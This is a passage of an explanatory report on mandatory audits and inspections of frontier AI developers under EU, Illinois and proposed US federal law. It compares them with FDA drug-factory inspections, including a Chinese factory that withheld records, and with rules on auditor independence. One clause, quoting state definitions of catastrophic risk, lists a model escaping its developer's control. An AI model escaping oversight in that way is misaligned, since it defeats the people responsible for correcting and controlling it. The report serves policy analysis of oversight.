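# Mandatory Inspections and Audits of AI Developers: How They Are Run and What Is Made Public

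## What a mandatory inspection of an AI developer is

A mandatory inspection of an AI developer is a legally required outside check on how the company builds, guards and releases its AI models. It concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments have only recently begun to write such checks into law. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to examine general-purpose models itself since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

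Strictly, an inspection is a check of premises, records or systems by a regulator, or by somebody acting for one, under legal powers. In a factory inspection, for example, an official has legal authority to enter the site and examine its records. Much of what is called inspection in debates about AI is really testing or auditing, and a company can pass one kind of check while failing another.

### Testing, auditing and inspecting

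In an evaluation, evaluators test the model itself by giving it questions or tasks and recording what it does. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for help in growing a dangerous virus but comply when the user presents the same request as a scene for a novel. Only someone using the model would find this, since the company's paperwork could be flawless.

An audit checks the company against stated requirements and usually ends in a signed report. It can find violations that questioning the model would not reveal. For example, a developer's published rules might require a safety committee to approve every model before release, while the minutes show that the committee met four days after the launch.

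An auditor tends to work from what the company hands over. An inspector with the right to look around a data center might find staff using an unreleased model outside the usual safeguards, on machines that appear in no inventory. Evaluators would never have received that model to test, and an auditor would have had no record of it to check.

These categories overlap in practice, since an auditor can commission tests and an inspector can read minutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that even rigorous tests of a model cannot settle whether its developer's safety claims hold, because risk also arises from the computing hardware and from the way the company governs itself. The paper calls the mistake an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from a part studied in isolation. It proposes auditing the entire organization, with deep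 access to non-public information. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), which quotes the institute's US policy director. The paper is a proposal as well as an analysis, though its argument about isolated tests holds regardless of that affiliation.

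Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything important. The researchers place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. A law that requires "an audit" could therefore yield anything from a review of supplied documents to a thorough investigation, depending on what the auditor may see and knows how to do.

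### Facilities and deployments

In this context, an AI developer's "facilities" include its offices, the data centers it uses, its models' weights, its records, and its internal use of models it has not released, which has no fixed location. No single site corresponds to a factory. The people who decide whether a model is ready work in the offices, while the model is trained and run in data centers, which another company often owns. The weights are the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, so a thief who copies them has the model. The records include test results, minutes, security logs, and incident reports.

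The legal definitions differ most on internal use. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which on its face puts many unreleased models beyond a Commission evaluation. The main US federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only in-house has not deployed it. However, separate clauses in the bill cover internal use. Large developers would send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally at least every three months, and the outside assessors of the very largest developers would also have to cover internal use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include it because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

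"Deployments" covers both the developer's public products and the systems that other organizations run using its model. The public products are the chatbot, the phone app, and the interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The other systems are run by an employer, a hospital or a public agency, and might include a tool for screening job applicants. The developer may know very little about these systems, and the faults that matter in them often come from local choices about data and staffing.

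US frontier laws mostly leave the second kind alone. They deal with catastrophic risk, which Illinois and California define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident; New York sets the human toll at 100. As Levi and colleagues explain, the model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants is nowhere near that definition, however many people it affects. The federal bill would keep the same division. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists state rules on how organizations use AI among the laws that the bill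 would preserve. (Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.)

### Who carries out the check

The nearest thing to a government inspector for frontier models is the European Commission, under the EU AI Act. It may evaluate a model if the documents it has already requested do not show whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must provide access or face a fine. The article granting this power does not require the Commission to evaluate any given model in any given year. It provides for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, but not for entry to a building.

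Illinois law requires the developer to hire a private outside firm to audit it, and the state sends no inspectors of its own. The firm examines whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. It then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains each deviation. Failure to have the audit done is a violation of the act, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

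Illinois requires each large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The act lists the topics that the framework must address, but as Levi and colleagues describe it, the act relies on the developer's own danger thresholds. An auditor could therefore truthfully certify full compliance even if the developer's rules are weak.

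The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to deal with this by adding a second check. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer had kept to its framework. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal license, would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is much harder to judge than compliance, and there is no settled method for doing it; applicants for a license would have to propose their own benchmarks and metrics to the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would hire the verifier, and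 the government could revoke the verifier's license.

An evaluator that a company admits voluntarily has neither kind of backing. The company invites an outside group to test a model or look at its procedures, and a contract sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely see those terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The evaluator may be more expert than any official and may see more, but the company can decline to invite it back. The law can require disclosure about these arrangements without making them compulsory. In Illinois, a developer releasing a new frontier model must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing it.

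### Where each regime stands in December 2026

No US law now in effect requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside safety audit. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm survey of the emerging rules. Both laws cover published safety information and incident reports, but neither state requires an audit. New York will also have an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

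| Regime | Companies in scope | Is an outside check compulsory? | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate; no routine audit | 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (law) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Yes, a yearly private audit | Act: 1 January 2027; audits: 1 January 2028 | Levi and colleagues |
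| California SB 53 (law) | Same computing and revenue thresholds for large developers | No | Act: January 2026 | Levi and colleagues; Tam |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Same thresholds, plus computing costs above $100 million for the model | No | Act: January 2027 | Levi and colleagues; Tam |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | Over 36 months, large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | It would be: a yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones | Audit: a year after enactment; verifier: a year after the first available license | U.S. House of Representatives |
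| White House Accord (voluntary) | The signatories' companies | No; it includes internal and external auditors as a voluntary measure | Signed 29 September 2026 | AP |

Illinois's financial threshold counts only revenue, so its audit requirement does not cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers. The federal bill also counts spending, and would cover a company that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI.

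Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) entry from early September shows no action after its referral to two House committees that day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and had suggested that the parts of a wider AI package, which the sponsors had split into separate bills, could be recombined in time for a December floor vote. Neither the hearing nor the merger appears to have happened. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, and on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

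Their main dispute is over state laws, including the one that requires the Illinois audit. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, and Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois, California and New York laws as its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, but that it would let state laws stand where they protect the public more than the federal law does. The Illinois law might well pass that test, since its auditor checks compliance with the whole act, while the federal auditor would check compliance with the developer's framework. The Trump administration also opposes the Illinois law and has set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state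 AI laws.

The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. They have some support from OpenAI, which backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal audit mandate (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Democrats, many of whom want stricter rules, take control of both chambers in January, but the president prefers self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Even if the new Congress passed the original text on its first day, no audit would be due before January 2028, about when the Illinois duty begins.

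Drug manufacturing is the natural comparison for AI development, because a drug's safety depends on a manufacturing process that the buyer cannot judge from the product. A tablet from a contaminated production line can look exactly like a sound one. Similarly, the user of an AI model sees only its answers and cannot tell from them whether the developer ran its safety tests, acted on the results or kept the weights secure.

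## How a drug factory inspection runs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this problem by sending investigators into factories to check whether companies follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how to make, test and document medicines. The rules leave most of the work to the manufacturer, which has to control its process closely enough to catch faults before they reach patients. The investigators assess whether it has that control.

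### Getting in

Section 704(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA enter a facility at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. Investigators begin a US inspection by handing over a notice of inspection, Form 482. They do not normally issue one abroad, according to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, a presentation by a senior FDA official (Sweeney, 2025).

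US officials cannot force their way into a factory in China or India. But if the owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the FDA may treat the factory's drugs as "adulterated" and stop them at the border, without having to show that anything is wrong with the drugs themselves.

The FDA runs three main types of drug factory inspection, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Before the FDA lets a new drug onto the market, investigators use a preapproval inspection to verify the data in the application and the factory's ability to make the drug. A surveillance inspection is a routine check of a factory whose drugs are already on sale. A for-cause inspection follows a specific warning, such as consumer complaints. Investigators also return to see whether a company has fixed earlier problems.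 GAO counts these follow-up visits as for-cause inspections, while BioPharm International's *New Year, Same Challenges* (2025) lists them separately.

Most visits are routine. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the FDA made 3,377 surveillance inspections and 355 for-cause inspections, counting drug and device factories together. It made another 156 to support decisions on applications. BioPharm International says only about a fifth of application reviews involve an inspection; for the others, the agency can rely on earlier visits or on records it demands from the company.

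The FDA decides which drug factories to inspect each year by ranking them by risk, taking into account the kind of drug, past recalls and the time since the last visit. Its catalog of human drug manufacturers had 5,953 sites at the end of fiscal year 2025, including 1,704 that made medical gases such as oxygen, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. It made 1,248 quality inspections that year, or roughly one for every five sites. Sweeney put the total number of investigators for human and animal drugs at 210 in October 2025.

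In April 2026 the agency also began a pilot of one-day assessments of lower-risk sites, including food plants and clinical research sites. *FDA Launches 1-Day Inspections Pilot* (Van Arnum, 2026) reports that the agency had done about 46 by late April and that most ended without objections. Investigators can stay longer if they see something serious.

### Inside the factory

Companies in the United States almost never know that investigators are coming. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA* reports that a GAO official told Congress the FDA has generally announced its visits abroad up to 12 weeks ahead. According to Sweeney, the FDA does this because investigators need visas, translators and safe travel, a wasted trip is expensive, and notice ensures that the right staff and records are on site.

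A plant inspection usually lasts three to seven days, according to RAPS's *FDA Form 483s From India*, an older article from a professional society for regulatory staff. During a surveillance inspection, investigators look at systems that may serve many drugs. GAO lists six: materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labeling, and laboratory controls.

Investigators spend much of their time comparing the factory with its paperwork. They may tour a filling line, then ask for the batch record, which documents how workers made one batch, and the validation report, which is the company's evidence that its process gives the same result every time. They may also ask for the list of corrective and preventive actions, where the company records problems and what it did about them. That list is especially useful because it can lead investigators to faults that nobody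 would notice on a tour.

At the end of the visit, investigators list any problems on a Form 483 and discuss them with the company's management. Each item is an observation, meaning something an investigator saw and objected to. The form is not the FDA's final decision on whether the company broke the rules. The investigators also write a longer internal account, the establishment inspection report, for the officials who will make that decision.

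### The reply and the classification

The company generally has 15 business days to answer a Form 483. It is not required to answer, but if it doesn't, the FDA may send it a warning letter, which is a published notice that the company has significantly violated the law. *FDA drafts guidance on best practices for responding to inspection observations* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency offered no specific guidance on answering a drug-manufacturing Form 483 until it issued a draft in March 2026. In the draft, the FDA complained of replies that left out relevant data, buried it in irrelevant data, or fixed the immediate problem without looking for its cause.

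Officials then weigh the form, the investigators' report, the evidence and the reply, and put the inspection into one of three classes. The FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* defines them as follows:

- *No action indicated*: the factory's compliance is acceptable, and usually it received no Form 483.
- *Voluntary action indicated*: investigators found objectionable conditions, but the FDA trusts the company to correct them.
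- *Official action indicated*: the factory's compliance is unacceptable.

The company's reply can change the result. When the violations look serious, officials provisionally label the inspection "potential official action" and decide its final class only after evaluating the reply. The FDA aims to finish within 90 days of the visit. It met its timeline goals 96% of the time in 2025, according to the FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

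The latest official counts cover slightly different periods, but they give a fair idea of how many cases reach each stage.

| Stage | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites making human drugs for the US market | 5,953 | End of fiscal year 2025 | FDA |
| Quality inspections, including 61 by foreign partner regulators | 1,309 | Fiscal year 2025 | FDA |
| No action indicated | 22% (about 290) | Fiscal year 2025 | FDA |
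| Voluntary action indicated | 60% (about 785) | Fiscal year 2025 | FDA |
| Official action indicated | 18% (about 235) | Fiscal year 2025 | FDA |
| Warning letters to drug manufacturers | More than 125, of which 15 followed records requests | Calendar year 2025 | FDA |
| Firms added to GMP import alerts | 76, of which 55 followed checks other than inspections | Calendar year 2025 | FDA |

In 2025, 82% of inspections had acceptable results, and nearly one in five ended in the worst class. The agency's general page on inspections gives the acceptable share as more than 90%, without naming a year. For the United States, FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* gives 92% for fiscal year 2024 and 78% for the following year. The real decline may be smaller, because the earlier percentage seems to count firms and the later one inspections.

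Severe action is much less common. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counts 135 warning letters on drugs and biologics that followed an inspection, 16 of which concerned clinical research. The other 119 amount to about one for every 11 quality inspections. Inspections led to at most 21 additions to import alerts, the notices that let border staff detain a company's products without examining them.

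For most companies, the case closes with a letter stating the classification. After an "official action" result, the FDA may refuse to approve new drugs from the factory, and it generally changes the classification only after investigators return and confirm the repairs. It can also call the company's managers to a meeting or ask for a recall. If the company still does not comply, the Justice Department can go to court to seek an injunction, a seizure of the drugs or a criminal conviction.

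### Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong, 2024

A company can let investigators in but still withhold information from them. Two FDA investigators visited the Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong factory in China from 18 to 22 March 2024 and asked for the validation report and a batch record for one of its over-the-counter drugs. The company supplied both but had blacked out the ingredient weights in one and the processing settings in the other, saying its top management required it to protect this information. The investigators also asked for all corrective and preventive actions since 2016 but received only those from 2024.

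On the factory floor, the investigators saw two filling machines that were labeled clean but had residue on them. One had missing screws and a broken motor housing panel, and the other appeared to be held together by cracked bands. Management would not let the investigators photograph the machines or enter one of the manufacturing rooms. The investigators warned that they would record these restrictions as refusals, and management acknowledged this, according to the FDA's later warning letter, *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024).

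| Date | Event | Days after the Form 483 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | Inspection ends; investigators issue the Form 483 | 0 |
| 15 April 2024 | Date of the company's reply | 24 |
| 20 August 2024 | FDA puts the company on an import alert | 151 |
| 30 October 2024 | FDA sends the warning letter | 222 |

The alert's date comes from the FDA's letter. *Limiting Plant Access and Sharing Redacted Documents Results in Import Alert* (Chapman, 2025) dates it a day earlier. Counted in US working days, the reply arrived one day after the usual 15, but the FDA still reviewed it in detail.

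The four-page Form 483 listed five observations but did not mention the refusals, according to Chapman, writing for Redica Systems, a company that sells analyses of inspection data. Redica's software rated most of the problems as major and none as critical, and Chapman concluded that the form alone would not have clearly predicted a warning letter. The FDA seems to have learned of the refusals from the investigators' longer report.

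In the warning letter, the FDA listed the refusals first and declared the company's drugs adulterated on that ground alone. It then cited three GMP violations, in cleaning and maintenance, production procedures, and laboratory controls. The FDA based the production violation partly on the blacked-out pages. The company said it had validated its process but did not provide the data, so the FDA cited it for failing to show that the process was under control.

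The FDA asked for complete, unredacted copies of the same records, an independent review of the company's cleaning, and test results for samples from every US batch that had not yet expired. Until it can inspect the factory properly, the agency may withhold approval of any new drug whose application lists the site. Eglovitch (2024) reports in *FDA warns Chinese drugmaker for refusing access during inspection* that the agency put the letter online on 19 November. That was eight months after the inspection and three months after the company's products became subject to the import alert.

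### The European procedure

In the EU, national medicines authorities carry out the inspections, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them for drugs with an EU-wide license. GMP-Verlag's *FDA Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* notes that a new version of the EMA's procedure for coordinating inspections has applied since 10 September 2026.

European inspectors grade each deficiency as well as judging the whole site. A critical deficiency has led to a product that harms patients, or carries a significant risk of doing so. A major deficiency is less dangerous but may, for example, result in a product that does not match its license. Any other departure from GMP is graded "other", though several of these together can add up to a major deficiency. The company therefore learns how seriously the inspectors take each fault. A Form 483 has no such grades, which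 is one reason a firm like Redica can sell its own grades.

Under the EU's medicines directive, an authority that finds a manufacturer compliant issues a GMP certificate within 90 days of the inspection. The certificate is usually reliable evidence of compliance for only three years after the inspection. If the authority finds serious non-compliance, it can enter a statement saying so in EudraGMDP, a shared database, so that authorities in other member states can act on it. The FDA does not issue GMP certificates; according to the FDA's *Inspections*, its public database of classifications serves that purpose instead.

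Despite these differences, the two sides use each other's work. Under a 2017 agreement with the EU, the FDA can rely on European inspections, and it has since made similar agreements with the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It can assign a partner's report to one of its own three classes, as it did with 61 of the inspections in the 2025 total.

### Unannounced visits

Unannounced inspections are meant to stop a company from using weeks of notice to clean its machines and rewrite its records. The FDA has tried them in India twice. Altaf Lal, who became head of its India office in 2013, proposed a pilot in which all inspections there would come at short notice or none, and he had approval by that December. Chemjobber (2019), a chemistry blog, quotes the journalist Katherine Eban, who called the results "instantaneous". In January 2014, investigators planned a surprise visit to a plant in northern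 India on a Monday. They feared that the plant had heard about it, which would have defeated the purpose of the visit, so they arrived on the Sunday.

Eban's account does not measure how much more investigators find when they come unannounced. The second pilot, which covered factories making human drugs, was supposed to do that. It began in India in March 2022 and later included China. Its terms, published in December 2022, called for more unannounced surveillance visits and a comparison of foreign and domestic inspections, covering the number and type of violations, the costs and benefits, and the effect of giving notice. The FDA completed an evaluation of the first phase, in India, in April 2023 and provided it to GAO. In October 2025 Sweeney said the whole pilot was about 61% complete and its evaluation was still in progress. She named staffing, logistics and cost as the main difficulties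 but gave no results.

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner at the time, Martin Makary, said foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency added that it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign firms knew its inspectors were coming.

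That statistic does not show what factories hide when they have notice, and the figures for drug factories alone show the opposite pattern. In fiscal year 2025, 21.6% of US drug inspections ended in "official action indicated", against 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China, according to the FDA. Chinese factories may have been better, or they may have used the warning to tidy up. The FDA also chooses sites by risk, so the inspected factories in one country may not resemble those in another. Only a comparison of announced and unannounced visits to similar factories could show which explanation is right. It is plausible that surprise inspections find more problems, and this fits what investigators report, but the public figures do not yet prove it.

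### How far the comparison with AI goes

The drug procedure transfers best to AI where it deals with information that only the company holds. An AI developer could black out a safety test as easily as the Tianjin company blacked out a batch record, and likewise claim that the contents are a trade secret. Drug law deters this by making refusal itself a ground for keeping the product off the market, while the EU AI Act relies on a fine. The sequence of observation, reply and classification could also suit AI, because it lets an investigator record a concern quickly without accusing anyone of breaking the law and gives the company a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

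The standard used in drug inspections is harder to copy for AI. The FDA could tell the Tianjin company exactly which federal rules it had broken, down to the paragraph on cleaning equipment. In Illinois, many of the substantive safety rules an auditor checks will come from the developer's own framework. Drug companies also write their own procedures, but federal rules require those procedures to be "adequate," and the FDA decides whether they are. Illinois law doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a developer's danger thresholds are adequate. Under the federal bill, licensed verifiers would judge this, but without detailed technical rules like the ones FDA investigators can cite.

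Software is also harder to tie to one place. The FDA's letter to the Tianjin company gives a street address, and customs officers can hold boxes shipped from that address. A developer can serve the same model from data centers in several countries, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. In other respects, software is easier to inspect than tablets. For example, a developer can store an exact copy of every version it has released, so a regulator could test an old model years later, when samples of a medicine would have expired.

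The FDA has to rank factories by risk because there are thousands of them and it has only 210 investigators for human and animal drugs. A regulator with a handful of frontier AI developers could visit all of them every year, but it would have very little to compare them with. An FDA investigator who finds a poorly maintained filling machine can draw on what the agency has seen in thousands of other plants, while nobody yet knows what a normal result would be for an AI developer's internal controls.

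Most published arguments about an "FDA for AI" concern approval before release, which is a different power from inspection. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Andrew Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that could require approval of certain dangerous algorithms before companies put them on the market. *Safe before sale* (Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended FDA-style oversight of the large models that other AI products depend on. Developers would have to prove safety at set approval points, and regulators would examine the evidence directly.

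Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer (2023), in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, oppose licensing AI, arguing that it would slow innovation and reduce competition. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more sympathetic but doubt that drug-style approval would fit frontier models without changes. They point out that a drug is a well-defined product, while it is hard to say where a regulated model begins and ends. The possible harms are also much less certain, and many parties develop, adapt and use the model. They think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these difficulties.

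The objection about delay is weaker against inspection, because a government could inspect AI developers without having to approve each model. The FDA inspects sites that make only products sold without an approved application. These are about 46% of the sites in its catalog, and most of them produce medical gas. But without approvals to withhold, the government would lack one of the FDA's strongest means of getting a company to fix what investigators find. Of nearly 10,000 drug applications and changes that needed a facility assessment in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the FDA had held up about 12% by May 2026 because of concerns about a factory.

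## Choosing who inspects and who pays them

FDA investigators are public employees, and a factory cannot choose which one inspects it. Lawmakers writing AI rules have mostly chosen to have developers hire their own inspectors. In Illinois, the developer will pick and pay its auditor, much as companies do for financial audits. The federal FRONTIER Act would also have developers hire licensed verifiers. In the EU, however, the Commission chooses who inspects.

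### Officials, hired auditors and licensed assessors

The main advantage of government inspectors is legal power. An agency can demand records, punish a refusal and draw on classified intelligence, for example about a foreign group's attempts to build a weapon. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, wants compulsory government reviews before release. On 17 November 2026 he said that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is easier to fix than the lack of capacity, since the government can clear private staff, as it does for defense contractors.

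Officials can run short of capacity too. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That clause protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through unexamined if the agency is understaffed. Any AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, which can pay far more than the civil service.

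Public employment does not guarantee independence either. A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as "regulatory capture", sometimes because its staff hope to work there later. A government can also weaken an inspectorate by leaving its posts empty, a real possibility under a president who prefers to let companies police themselves.

Private auditors cost taxpayers little and can pay market salaries. Brundage and colleagues favor a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff. They also propose supervising these auditors through an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government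 would approve the body's standards.

Licensing assessors leaves inspections to private staff but gives the government some control over them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing assessors instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law, which would be harder to change as models develop. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, hopes for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill deals only with catastrophes, which are rare, so a verifier could do careless work for years before an outcome exposed it.

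### The independence rules

Each set of rules forbids some ties between assessor and developer and allows others. The Illinois rules below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed. The EU rules come from Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the outside experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a general-purpose model.

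| Assessor | Who does the hiring | Test of independence | Rule on pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Developer | No financial interest in either direction | Not tied to the audit's results | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU independent expert | Commission | Commission weighs shared ownership, staff and recent contracts | None in Articles 3 and 4 | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act auditor (bill) | Developer | No financial interest in either direction | Not tied to the audit's results | U.S. House of Representatives |
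| FRONTIER Act licensed verifier (bill) | Developer | Independence from the AI industry | Left to regulations | U.S. House of Representatives |

**Illinois.** Ownership is the clearest example of a financial interest, so neither the auditor nor the developer can own part of the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it would also exclude a firm that earns most of its income from consulting for the same developer. The rule on pay prevents the developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor that reports serious violations may still lose next year's contract.

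The state does not approve the developer's choice of auditor. The act sets no minimum term and no limit on how long one firm may serve, so a developer could drop a strict auditor after a single report or keep a lenient one for a decade. The act otherwise relies on disclosure, requiring the auditor's report to list the people who did the work, any conflicts of interest they have, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts.

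The auditor must also be competent, which includes having experience "employing or contracting with" people who know about frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that part of the requirement by bringing in specialists.

When choosing an expert, the European Commission must consider whether they share ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider any earlier work as a Commission evaluator and the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission could still appoint someone who had tested a competitor's model a few months earlier if it judged the connection harmless.

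Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. Neither article imposes a waiting period afterward, so an expert could apparently take a job with the company right after evaluating it.

The company can object to an expert in writing, with reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria, if a change of circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt, or if the expert does not protect confidential information.

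The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, and it can keep a standing list and choose from it without another competition. It can also use public procurement or appoint experts directly from the scientific panel that advises it on AI. A standing list should speed up urgent evaluations, though a short one would mean using the same few people repeatedly.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses almost the same independence rules as Illinois for the yearly compliance audit of large developers. Its separate rules for licensed verifiers would affect only the very largest developers. The government could raise the revenue and spending thresholds for both groups by regulation but not lower them.

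Most of the rules for verifiers have not been written yet. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them. The rules would have to address conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for independence. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole. Read literally, that requirement would be difficult to meet for a verifier whose customers are all AI developers, and the bill would require only AI developers to hire verifiers.

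The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved plan or failed to keep up with the technology. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified did not meet the bill's safety standard, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

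In return, nobody could sue the verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct. This protection would encourage firms to enter the market, since a single lawsuit might otherwise bankrupt them. It would also remove one reason for them to be careful, so the risk of losing their license would be their main incentive to do the job well.

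Brundage and colleagues want stronger safeguards than any of these texts contains. They propose waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Two California proposals

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was one of two California bills from 2025 that took different approaches to the supply of assessors. It proposed a public register of AI auditors, who would enroll with a state agency before doing the audits that the bill covers. Members of the public could report misconduct. Enrollment is a lighter control than licensing, because the state would record who the auditors are without first approving their methods. The register would be useful because it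 would keep complaints about a firm in one place.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers that volunteered. An early version would have given certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by their AI. That defense might have attracted volunteers, but it would also have made certificates more valuable and so given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act would instead give legal protection to the assessor.

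### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, already required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit by an approved private auditor. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 factories and picked about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

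- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of sites and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

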